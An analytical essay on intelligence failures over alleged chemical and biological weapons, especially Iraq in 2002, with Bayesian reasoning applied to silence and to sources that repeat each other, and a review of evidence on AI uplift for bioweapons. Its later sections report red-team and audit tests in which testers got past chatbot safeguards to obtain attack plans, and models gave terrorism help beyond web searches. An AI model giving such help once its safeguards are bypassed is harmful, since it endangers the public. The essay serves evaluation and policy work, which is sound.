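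The judgment about Iraq's biological weapons rested mostly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. That service passed nearly 100 reports from him to the Americans but would not let them debrief him. Three other sources supplied one report each. One later took his story back, and another was known to be a fabricator before the estimate was published. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile plants used. Analysts knew about the wall in 2001 but speculated that it was a temporary structure the Iraqis had put up to fool them.

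The chemical judgment rested mainly on satellite photographs of tanker trucks, of a type Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were a sign of chemical weapons, that so many trucks meant the army already had the weapons, and that if the army had them, Iraq must have made more within the past year. If each of these three inferences had an 80% chance of being right and nothing else supported the conclusion, the conclusion would have had about a 51% chance of being right. The commission thought the trucks could just as well have been carrying water or standing by for fires.

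The apparent rise in truck movements may not have happened. Analysts began seeing more trucks in March 2002, the same month the United States began photographing suspect sites and depots much more often. One of the most suspicious sites, Al Musayyib, had not been regularly observed before, so nobody knew what normal activity there looked like.

The agencies based their estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile on old accounts. UN inspectors had never reconciled Iraq's declarations with what they found, and nobody could do so after they left in 1998. In 1999 the agencies used this discrepancy to estimate a stockpile of 10 to 100 tons. In October 2002 they raised it to between 100 and 500 tons. The upper figure partly reflected how much Iraq had owned before 1991. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that the agencies might also have failed to allow for the decay of any stock Iraq had in 1991.

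Analysts also took goods with civilian or ordinary military uses as evidence of weapons programmes. Most agencies thought that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, although the tubes matched the size and material of rockets that it had declared in 1996. Analysts thought that Iraq was making more chlorine than civilians needed, but the survey group found a national shortage of chlorine and badly corroded plants.

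Other major intelligence services also believed Iraq had such weapons. Britain's Butler Review and inquiries in Australia and Israel later examined their errors.

### Jihadists after September 11

Peter Bergen (CTC Sentinel, 2026) describes how the Bush administration came to fear terrorists with such weapons. In October 2001 someone posted anthrax to journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The letters carried jihadist slogans and seemed to show that terrorists were now using biological weapons in the United States. The anthrax was real, but the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was not a jihadist but Bruce Ivins, an American government scientist with access to secure laboratories. That November, bin Laden told a journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons, a claim that was easy to make and useful to him whether or not it was true.

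In January 2003, after a preliminary test, British police announced that they had found traces of ricin, a poison from castor beans, in a London flat. Further laboratory tests found no ricin, but the public learned this only in 2005, after the suspects' trial. Bergen records that one of the suspects, Kamel Bourgass, had nonetheless tried to make the poison.

The discovery of al-Qa'ida's program in Afghanistan made some extra worry reasonable, but what jihadists actually used over the next two decades was crude.

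Whether people outside the AI companies can check the evidence for today's warnings about AI and biological weapons matters more than who gives the warnings. Bergen thinks these warnings are less likely to be hype because they come from AI industry leaders and not from politicians. That is a weak reason to trust them, because company leaders have interests of their own, and the Bush administration's warnings drew on the work of career professionals who believed what they wrote.

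### What the four have in common

| Claim | Main evidence | What officials concluded | What now seems true | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Refugees' accounts and one laboratory's findings | Soviet-backed forces were using toxins | Bee faeces, along with illness and ordinary battle injuries | Microscopes, other laboratories and repeat interviews |
| Al-Shifa, 1998 | One soil sample and an inferred link to bin Laden | The plant was helping to make VX | It made medicines, and nobody has proved any weapons work | Tests for the owner and officials' own doubts, neither conclusive |
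| Iraq, 2002 | One human source, photographs of trucks and old accounts | Iraq had biological and chemical weapons | Iraq had destroyed them about a decade earlier | A search of the country after the invasion |
| London ricin, 2003 | A preliminary test | Police had found ricin | A man had tried to make ricin, but there was none | Further laboratory tests |

In each case, the accused had done or wanted something similar. The Soviet Union had an enormous biological weapons program, though no one has found evidence that it used trichothecenes. Sudan's government had sheltered bin Laden, Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and Bourgass wanted ricin. Officials therefore had good reason to think the accusation likely before they looked at the new evidence, and this seems to have made them less careful with it. CIA analysts accepted Curveball's story partly because it fitted what they already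 believed about Iraq.

Investigators gave too little attention to ordinary explanations. For about three years, American investigators had samples of yellow spots that a microscope would have identified as pollen. In October 2002 the CIA received documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, and the agency took months to examine them. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised them as forgeries as soon as it saw them. One described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

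Luck exposed most of the missed programs, but routine checks could have tested most of the evidence behind these false alarms, through a second laboratory, a repeat interview or a comparison with photographs already on file. Such checks could have shown that the evidence was bad, but they could not have proved that Iraq had no weapons. An analyst who discarded Curveball's claims would have returned to the agencies' late-1990s view that Iraq *could* have biological weapons, which was much closer to the truth than the 2002 wording that Iraq "has" them.

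### Overcorrection

The agencies' mistakes about Iraq in 2002 came partly from their mistakes before 1991. In November 1990 they had judged Iraq unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they discovered a much more advanced program than any intelligence service had described. They had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later admitted to more than 30,000. Analysts concluded that Iraq was very good at hiding its weapons programs and that they should expect it to have more than they could see.

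That lesson was sensible in 1991, but Iraq then destroyed its weapons in secret, which later made it hard to prove that they were gone. In 1995, after Hussein Kamal defected, Iraq made much fuller admissions. These were largely true, but they also confirmed that Iraq had been lying for years, and analysts took them as a reason to suspect that it was still hiding something.

In *Misreading Intentions*, an internal study from 2006, the CIA accepted that what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was mostly accurate (quoted in PJ Media, *We Didn't Know Nothing*, 2012). Its analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed, because Iraq had a long history of deception and outwardly was behaving much as before.

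By 2002, hardly any evidence could have counted against the analysts' view. They treated Iraq's explanation that the aluminium tubes were for rockets as a cover story. Inspectors had searched for mobile laboratories for years without finding any, and the CIA told a senior policymaker that this showed the laboratories were "well hidden".

The WMD Commission criticized analysts for letting their suspicion that Iraq had kept some weapons harden until they wanted proof that it had none. It did not blame them for the suspicion itself. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons, and even a source among those few would have left doubts. It is reasonable for analysts to raise an estimate after a nasty surprise, but they also have to be able to lower it. To do that, they need to decide what they would expect to see if the program had stopped.

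Bergen sees a similar swing after September 11, when senior officials who had previously discounted al-Qa'ida became so preoccupied with terrorists using weapons of mass destruction that Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. False alarms can also make true warnings harder to believe, as the yellow rain charge probably did with the true accusation about Soviet biological weapons.

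### How the caveats disappeared

The people closest to the evidence were often less sure than the officials who announced it. The wording about Iraq's mobile laboratories shows how the doubts fell away, even though Curveball remained the main source throughout:

1. In December 2000, the agencies cited "credible reporting from a single source" and added that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced any biological agent.
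2. In October 2001, the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents.
3. In September 2002, George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production units.
4. In October 2002, the agencies attributed the claim in their estimate to multiple sources and described Curveball as "credible". Analysts apparently meant that his designs were technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.
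5. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. He and his staff had spent days removing doubtful material from the speech.

Meanwhile, private doubts about Curveball were growing. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service that handled Curveball called him crazy and possibly a fabricator, but warned that the service would deny this officially. On 19 December an officer from the division argued at a meeting that the CIA should not rely on him. The official who wrote up the meeting put the reasons for believing Curveball before the doubts. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in the handling service's country reported that nobody had been able to verify his information.

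None of this reached Powell. The division chief says he warned Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, in the days before the speech, and both men deny it. The commission could not settle who was right, but it found that the criticism became milder when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgments. A retired CIA officer who had worked on the earlier yellow rain case, however, wrote that analysts and senior policymakers in that case "did not like the answer" when officers in the field found no credible evidence of attacks.

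Much of the failure came from people assuming that someone else had checked. The Defense Department's human intelligence service, which distributed Curveball's reports, saw its job as passing them on and left analysts to decide whether he was truthful. Analysts could judge whether his story was plausible, but not whether he had been where he said he was. Senior managers relied on the analysts. The division chief did not press the matter at first because he assumed there must be sources other than Curveball.

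The agencies dropped the caveats from their estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile within three months. In October 2002 they wrote that they had "little specific information" and that Iraq "probably" had at least 100 tons of chemical agent. In an estimate published in January 2003, they wrote that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons.

Poor record-keeping made corrections hard to pass on. In May 2002 the Defense Department's human intelligence service issued a notice that one of the sources who seemed to support Curveball was a fabricator. But the service did not recall his report or attach the notice to the electronic copy, so analysts had to remember the warning. By July his claims were back in use, and Powell repeated them in his speech. The CIA did not formally withdraw Curveball's own reports until May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

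## How far should silence or ambiguous evidence move a judgment?

The CIA told a policymaker that years of failed searches showed Iraq's mobile laboratories were "well hidden", treating the failure to find them as evidence that they existed. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, explains why that can't be right. Analysts can also use the rule to weigh evidence that fits more than one explanation, and reports that may all come from the same person.

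### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds, which divide the probability that a claim is true by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is then:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the prior, the probability an analyst gives the claim before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Dividing the revised odds by one plus those odds gives the probability the analyst should assign to the claim afterwards.

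Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of a country that moves troops to a border. If an analyst thinks such a move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2. An analyst who had put the chance of war at 10% should then raise it to about 18%, and one who had put it at 50% should raise it to about 67%.

Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in tests of the method, thought one attraction was that analysts did not have to keep defending their earlier conclusions. They assumed each explanation in turn was true, estimated how likely the evidence would then be, and left the arithmetic to a machine. Critics objected that analysts would disagree about the numbers. Zlotnick replied that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much, but less visibly. Other CIA practitioners reported in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*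 that their results on the Middle East were less satisfying than those on two simpler problems.

The numbers in the examples below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for real weapons programs. The examples are meant only to show how far each kind of evidence moves the judgment.

### Silence

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret weapons program, and a search then finds nothing. If there is no program, the search is certain to find nothing, leaving aside false detections. If there is one, the chance of finding nothing depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the search would notice a real program.

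If a real program had a 30% chance of being detected, it would escape notice 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 0.7, so silence would lower the odds from 0.25 to 0.175 and the probability only from 20% to about 15%. If the chance of detection were 90%, the ratio would be 0.1 and the probability would fall to about 2%.

Silence about the Soviet program after 1972 should not have reassured Western governments, because they had cut back the staff who might have noticed a new program. American and British agencies made the opposite mistake over Iraq in the winter of 2002–3, after UN inspectors had returned. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) points out that the agencies did not reassess their judgments as the inspectors kept finding nothing, even at what was supposed to be a key biological weapons site.

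An empty search can never make a program more likely, because finding nothing is at least as probable without a program as with one. If the hiding is perfect, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the search changes nothing. Suppose that half of the 20% chance of a program is for one so well hidden that no search would find it, and half is for an ordinary program that a search would find 90% of the time. After an empty search, the chance that there is any program falls to about 12%, but the chance that a program, if there is one, is the well-hidden kind rises from 50% to about 91%. The CIA could therefore fairly conclude that any mobile laboratories were well hidden, but it should also have become less sure that there were any.

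Finding no evidence of a weapons program is evidence against one when someone has looked hard in the right place. Donald Rumsfeld's saying as US Secretary of Defense, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is nearly true only when the detection probability is close to zero. Jervis notes that Albania's chemical weapons program went undetected for years. Analysts can often learn more from silence by checking for particular signs. Jervis lists two that were missing in Iraq. There was no sign that Iraq was buying centrifuge parts other than the aluminium tubes, and no sign of the safety measures that mobile laboratories for biological weapons would have needed.

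Agencies also have to record what people did not see. According to Jervis, CIA officers rarely pressed their sources about what they had not seen, and when a Senate committee later asked for negative evidence, the agencies struggled to find it in their files. In early 2002 the CIA also told its officers around the world to look for information about Iraqi weapons, which made them more likely to report some whether or not the weapons existed. British intelligence avoided this problem in the Second World War. When it heard early reports of a new German weapon, it worded its questions to other agents so that they could not guess what it expected.

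### Signs that fit both explanations

Suppose observers would see a certain kind of truck at 80% of chemical weapons sites and at 60% of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33. If an analyst initially gave a particular site a 5% chance of being a chemical weapons site, seeing the truck should raise that only to about 6.6%. An analyst who knew only the 80% figure might mistake the truck for strong evidence, because the strength of the evidence also depends on how often such trucks appear at innocent sites.

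American analysts made roughly this mistake with the tanker trucks they saw in satellite photographs of Iraq. The trucks had accompanied chemical weapons in the past, so analysts could reasonably expect them wherever there were chemical weapons. But conventional munitions also pose safety risks that call for such trucks. Jervis adds that if Iraq had stopped making chemical weapons, it would have had to find another use for the trucks. Similarly, analysts took Iraq's use of middlemen to buy the aluminium tubes as a sign that the tubes were for enriching uranium. But UN resolutions also barred Iraq from importing such tubes for ordinary rockets, so it would have needed middlemen either way.

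Weak signs can add up. Ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would move a 5% prior to about 48%. Jervis defends the agencies against the charge that they were wrong to draw a strong conclusion from many doubtful pieces of evidence. But one innocent explanation often accounts for several of the signs at once. For example, sanctions alone could explain Iraq's front companies, middlemen and odd purchases.

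Zlotnick describes how this happens as a crisis builds. A large country threatens a small neighbour, puts out hostile propaganda and places its forces on alert. By then, the only believable alternative to an invasion is an attempt to frighten the neighbour into giving way. Troops moving to the border fit that explanation almost as well as they fit an invasion, so the ratio is close to 1. After an invasion, though, the same movements look like an obvious warning.

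For the same reason, counting the pieces of evidence consistent with each explanation isn't enough. The US National Academies list another objection, that counting ignores how plausible each explanation was to begin with.

### Why denial and concealment prove so little

A government with a secret weapons program will deny having one, and so will a government without one, so a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Concealment is more informative only if innocent governments rarely do it. Suppose that 95% of guilty governments would obstruct inspectors. If only 10% of innocent governments would too, obstruction has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and raises a 20% prior probability of guilt to about 70%. If 70% of innocent governments would, the ratio is about 1.36 and the probability rises only to about 25%.

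Iraq turned out to be much closer to the second case. Jervis uses postwar studies to explain why a government that had destroyed its weapons kept behaving as if it still had them. Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he was still armed. He feared that unlimited inspections would help the United States find and kill him, and his government saw private meetings between its scientists and foreigners as a threat. Iraqi scientists could not account for some anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid to tell him.

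Few people would have believed these explanations in 2002, so it would be unfair to expect analysts to have known that the ratio was so low. But they could have treated Iraqi deception as a possibility to test. According to Jervis, American and British agencies treated it as a fact. When they intercepted orders to remove all traces of forbidden weapons from military bases, they read the orders as further deception, though a government that wanted to show it had given up its weapons might have sent the same orders. Jervis remarks that nobody would have drawn the same conclusion about Canada, which is reasonable because the prior for Canada would have been tiny. But analysts who used Iraq's past to interpret the orders could not also count the orders as new support for what they already believed.

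Some concealment reveals a weapons program, usually because of what it hides. When Western experts visited Soviet biological sites in 1991, the chambers for testing explosive dispersal were stronger evidence than the memorised cover stories, because a maker of medicines would have no reason to build such chambers.

### Reports that repeat each other

Suppose three independent sources each report a weapons program, and each report is four times as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't. The combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, which raises a 10% prior to about 88%. If all three reports come from one person, or from people repeating him, they count as one report. The ratio is then 4, and the probability is about 31%.

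The agencies made this error with Curveball when their October 2002 estimate attributed his claims about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Jervis explains that analysts miscounted sources partly because the CIA, to protect those sources, gave analysts only a general description of each one. The description could change from one report to the next, so the same person could look like several.

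*From Unreliable Sources*, a paper on how to weigh human testimony, explains when agreement between sources is informative. If two people who have never communicated each guess a seven-digit number, the probability that they give the same one is one in ten million, so an analyst learns a lot when two such sources match, even if both are unreliable. On a yes-or-no question, about seven independent sources have to give the same answer before the probability of chance agreement falls below 1%. Analysts should therefore look for agreement on details that sources would be unlikely to guess.

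Detail from a single source does not make a claim more likely to be true. "Iraq has mobile laboratories of this design at this site" is less likely to be true than "Iraq has biological weapons", because more things could be wrong with it. Curveball's detailed story nevertheless helped to persuade people.

Sources can also agree without having communicated, if they want the same thing. Iraqi exiles who hoped for an invasion had reason to report weapons whether or not there were any. *From Unreliable Sources* suggests that if agencies had traced the reports back, they would have reached political organisations in the West. Jervis thinks the agencies themselves mostly discounted sources from the main exile group, although the vice president's office did not. He is more concerned that CIA analysts raised their estimates of chemical weapons, and became more confident in them, partly because of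 what Curveball had said about biological ones. A government making one kind of weapon is more likely to make another, but an analyst who then uses the chemical estimate to support the biological one has counted Curveball's story twice.

Something similar happens when analysts use what they already believe to decide whether a source is reliable. Zlotnick noticed this in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never send missiles to Cuba were slow to believe refugees who said they had seen some. In 2002 the bias favored the source. Some CIA officers apparently thought the way to check Curveball was to see whether his information fitted with everything else, and it did, possibly because he had looked it up on the internet.

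### Would better reasoning have got Iraq right?

Jervis thinks analysts who had avoided all these mistakes would have been less certain about Iraq but would not have reached the opposite conclusion. In his view, the most reasonable judgment in 2002 was that Iraq probably had active programs and a small stockpile, with a lot of room for doubt. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had lied to inspectors for years and had the money and the experts to start again.

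The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose Iraq's history justified a prior of 80%. An analyst who believes that three independent sources have confirmed the program, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, ends up over 99% confident. If all three turn out to be worthless, the analyst should go back to 80%, not to 20%, because moving below the prior requires evidence against the program's existence.

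Jervis mainly criticises the agencies and the politicians for not realising how much of their case rested on prior beliefs. When the CIA showed President Bush the evidence it could make public, he asked whether this was the best they had, and George Tenet, the CIA's director, called the case a "slam-dunk". Jervis thinks Bush was reacting to the specific evidence and Tenet to how plausible the whole picture seemed.

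A former manager of intelligence estimates, writing in The American Interest (2007), argued that each day on which inspectors found nothing should have weakened confidence that Iraq had weapons. This is a good objection to what the agencies did after their October 2002 estimate, but not to the estimate itself, since the inspectors had not yet returned. How far confidence should have fallen depends on how likely the inspectors were to find weapons if Iraq had them. Jervis reports a British inquiry's finding that the inspectors had time to follow up only half the leads that Britain gave them. If that gave them about a 50% chance of finding weapons, an initial 80% probability that Iraq had them would have fallen to about 67% by the time of the invasion. With a 90% chance of detection, it would have fallen to about 29%. Better reasoning might therefore have reversed the conclusion by March 2003,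 but only if the inspections were much more thorough than the British finding suggests.

The prior itself may have been too high. In 1995 the defector Hussein Kamal told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological weapons and that the programs were moribund. Jervis cannot explain why the agencies paid so little attention to his account. If they had given it more weight, the 2002 estimate would have started from a lower probability.

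Others blame politics for the failure. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) summarises Paul Pillar's argument that most so-called intelligence failures come from bad leadership. Jervis answers that the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had active programs, and that the American agencies resisted strong pressure to link Iraq with al-Qa'ida. He accepts that the political climate encouraged too much certainty, and suspects that analysts stopped examining the evidence carefully once they knew the war was coming. That would explain why inspections that found nothing had so little effect.

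### Are such failures inevitable?

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, is gloomier than Jervis. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often dismiss correct warnings. He also argued that the usual remedies, such as planning for the worst case or appointing a devil's advocate, either are impractical or create new problems while solving old ones.

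Israel's experience in 1973 shows how correcting for one error can cause another. Its military command thought an attack more likely in May than in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff lost so much credibility that he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. American agencies erred in the opposite order, underestimating Iraq before 1991 and overestimating it in 2002. Reforms can also reverse direction. A review of Betts's later book in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007) recounts that overseers called for tighter limits on sharing secrets after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames turned out to be a Soviet spy. A decade later, after September 11, the main recommendation was to share more.

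The American Interest's reviewer called Betts a fatalist but admitted that it is hard to show he is wrong. Betts is surely right that some failures will always happen, but that doesn't tell us how many. Demanding more proof before raising an alarm makes false alarms less likely but real programs easier to miss. But looking at yellow spots under a microscope, or finding out whether three reports came from one man, makes a false alarm less likely without making a real program harder to spot. Betts allows for modest improvements of this kind. In *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review for the CIA's journal, Dujmovic (2007) also takes from Betts the point that analysts can be wrong for the right reasons, so a bad outcome doesn't prove bad reasoning.

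*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* argues that analysts should assess uncertainty instead of trying to eliminate it, because trying to eliminate it can make estimates less accurate and less useful. This advice is more practical than pessimism or another round of reform. For Iraq, following it would have meant saying "probably" and explaining how much that judgment relied on the country's past.

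### "No AI-enabled attack has happened, so uplift is small"

Some people in the debate about AI also argue from silence. They say that if AI gave attackers much help with biological weapons, someone would have used it by now. To weigh this argument, an analyst has to estimate how likely an attack would have been by now if AI did help that much.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a group trying to carry out a biological attack has a 1% chance of eventually succeeding if uplift is small and a 10% chance if it is large, and that the analyst starts with a 30% probability that uplift is large. How far silence should lower that probability depends on how many groups are trying and how likely each is to have finished its preparations.

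| Groups trying | Chance that each has finished preparing | Chance of no attack so far if uplift is large | Chance of no attack so far if uplift is small | Revised probability that uplift is large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 90% | 99% | 28% |
| 5 | 100% | 59% | 95% | 21% |
| 50 | 20% | 36% | 90% | 15% |
| 50 | 100% | 0.5% | 61% | 0.4% |

The absence of an attack lowers the analyst's estimate only from 30% to 28% when there are five groups and most have not finished, but it is nearly conclusive when there are fifty and all have had enough time.

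Nobody has a reliable count of such groups, but the top row is probably closer to the truth. Known attempts by terrorists to make biological weapons are rare and slow. Aum Shinrikyo took about two and a half years to get from seeking Ebola samples to its subway attack, and it used sarin, a chemical weapon, in that attack. By 2025 several AI developers could not rule out that their models would help novices. A group that started in 2025 and took as long as Aum would still be preparing in December 2026.

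Silence is even weaker evidence if an attack could pass for a natural outbreak, or if investigators could miss AI's part in it. It also goes out of date. Zlotnick warned that evidence about a government's current policy loses value over time because the policy may change. AI models change faster than most governments' policies, so the absence of attacks by people using 2024 models is poor evidence about 2026 models.

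Successful precautions can produce the same silence as a harmless model. Betts cites a similar paradox in warnings of war, where a warning looks wrong if it leads the enemy to call off the attack. If safeguards are stopping attackers from getting help, the lack of attacks is evidence that little uplift is reaching them, but not that the models would give little without the safeguards.

In every row of the table, the absence of attacks should make the analyst think large uplift at least slightly less likely. But it is easy to read too much into a run of quiet years. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice.

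If AI provided large uplift, failed attempts, arrests and better results from volunteers working with AI would probably appear sooner and more often than an attack. Finding none of these after a serious search would be much stronger evidence that uplift is small than the absence of attacks is.

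## What can tests of AI models show about uplift?

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether volunteers get better results when they work with AI, and AI developers also test their own models. None of these tests involves a real attacker, so they provide evidence about only two of the five links between an intention and a weapon: access (here, whether a model will help someone who asks) and improvement.

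Some tests come much closer to real weapons work than others. Benchmarks test the model alone on exam questions. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and judge how useful the model's answers are. Planning studies compare the plans volunteers write with and without a model, and laboratory trials make the same comparison for practical lab work.

### Benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test contains troubleshooting questions like those that come up in laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model answered 43.8% correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% correctly within their own specialities. On another benchmark they describe, every AI agent tested beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for laboratory robots.

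A low score on such a test would be good evidence against uplift, because a user can't get answers from a model that can't produce them. A high score is much weaker evidence for uplift, since the user still has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong, and then do the work.

A 2026 study came a little closer to real use by giving biology problems to novices instead of to the model alone. All the tasks were done on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This is a large effect, but Chan and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with laboratory results. The study is evidence that AI can help beginners with the parts of a project that are done on a computer.

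### Whether a model will answer

Two tests in 2026 measured whether AI models would give terrorists useful information, which is separate from whether the models have it. *Guardrails Under Test*, published in CTC Sentinel in July, describes a pilot by the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism. Its staff graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused outright 57% of the time. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would find, which the testers checked by running equivalent searches and grading the difference.

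Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. This count is weaker evidence about biological and chemical weapons than it may seem, because it includes explosives, and the article's most serious examples concern explosives. A model also needed only one such answer in about 90 responses to be counted. The testers call their figures lower bounds because they asked each question once and never followed up. But 23 of the models were open-weight, and two of the models tested had no working safeguards, so the average is a poor guide to what a customer of a large company's chatbot would get.

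The other test came from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In spring 2026 its staff tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that each chatbot produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours. Each time, the testers set off safeguards and got past them. The plans were for bombs and for attacks on the electricity grid, and GAO's published results do not cover biological weapons. But a newspaper could truthfully write that chatbots had given government testers viable plans for mass-casualty attacks, and a reader could easily take that to include biological weapons.

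GAO found that the information was not new and that AI had put it together in hours instead of weeks or months, which would be uplift in speed. The published summary includes no comparison with a team working without AI, so the amount of time saved is an estimate.

Both results bear on access. Neither shows that a person who received the answers could have done anything with them.

### Experts playing the attacker

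Red-teaming by specialists comes closer to measuring uplift, because the people judging the answers know what makes developing weapons difficult. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released in September 2026, describes one such exercise in unusual detail. Experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and then scored its contribution from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple search, 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, 3 meant it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 meant it was like having one of the world's leading experts.

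The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the three chemists rated the model at about the level of a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0. With so few raters, one person's opinion matters a great deal. If the first two chemists both gave it a 3, the median is 3 and the mean is 2, and on Anthropic's scale a 2 and a 3 are given to quite different models.

Each score also compares the model with what the expert imagines doing without it, which nobody measured. Experts' scores are hard to apply to beginners. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of tenfold or more and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, and those who didn't know how carried them forward.

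In a second exercise, Anthropic tested whether AI could substitute for rare expertise. It paired five biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled at using AI models, and gave each team 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an engineered disease. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best non-specialist beat one of the specialists on every measure. Anthropic concluded that AI had largely closed the gap in expertise. This is plausible, but every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how close the three non-specialists, who all had doctorates, would have come using a search engine.

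### Planning studies

Planning studies compare how well people do on paper with and without AI. In 2024, OpenAI had 100 participants work on questions about creating biological threats, some with GPT-4 and the internet and others with the internet alone. Chan and colleagues describe the result as at most a mild gain in accuracy that was not statistically significant.

The same year, RAND published a study that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without AI models. Experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 64% of the time. Useless models would be expected to produce such a result, but with only 15 teams, moderately useful ones could plausibly produce it too.

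By July 2026 the studies had become larger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights asked 527 people with a little scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In the chemical, biological and radiological domains, each participant played a lone attacker with $7,500. One group planned with an unreleased AI model, a second used a search engine, and a third started with the search engine and then revised its plans using the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

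The researchers decided in advance that uplift would be material if the model improved plans by at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising. The improvement also had to be statistically significant in both groups after correcting for the number of measures tested. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains. In chemistry, the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans, but not the science. After Amazon added safeguards, the researchers tested the model again, and it no longer met the standard.

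A rule this strict can miss real effects. If a model helped people starting from scratch but did little for those who already had a plan, the study would record no material uplift. Gupta and colleagues found at least one domain where the two effects were significant and pointed in opposite directions. For biology and chemistry, they therefore showed only that uplift did not reach a fairly demanding standard.

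The study also measured uplift separately from the quality of instruction, which benchmarks can't do. Experts judged that the model taught at expert level in 69% of chemistry cases and 19% of biology cases. Yet people with a search engine did about as well on the science as people with the model. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the graders' views on which would have worked are informed guesses.

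### In the laboratory

Only a laboratory trial can show whether AI helps someone complete the practical work. In December 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reported a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, and the other five could use only the internet.

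On the first attempt, three of the five volunteers with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. In groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. The paper's totals after a second attempt are four out of five with AI and three out of five without, but its account of who succeeded adds up to only two in the group without AI. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The researchers concluded that the task had been too easy to separate the groups.

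Some researchers think that studies in which volunteers use AI models will always be too small and too varied for formal statistics, and should concentrate on observing how people use the models. Observation did reveal useful details. An early version of the AI setup, with voice and video, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none, and some people said o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed them down. But officials who have to decide whether a model is dangerous need to know roughly how large its effect is, and observation can't show that.

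*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model how researchers produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and no instructions beyond each task's goal. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off. The other had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

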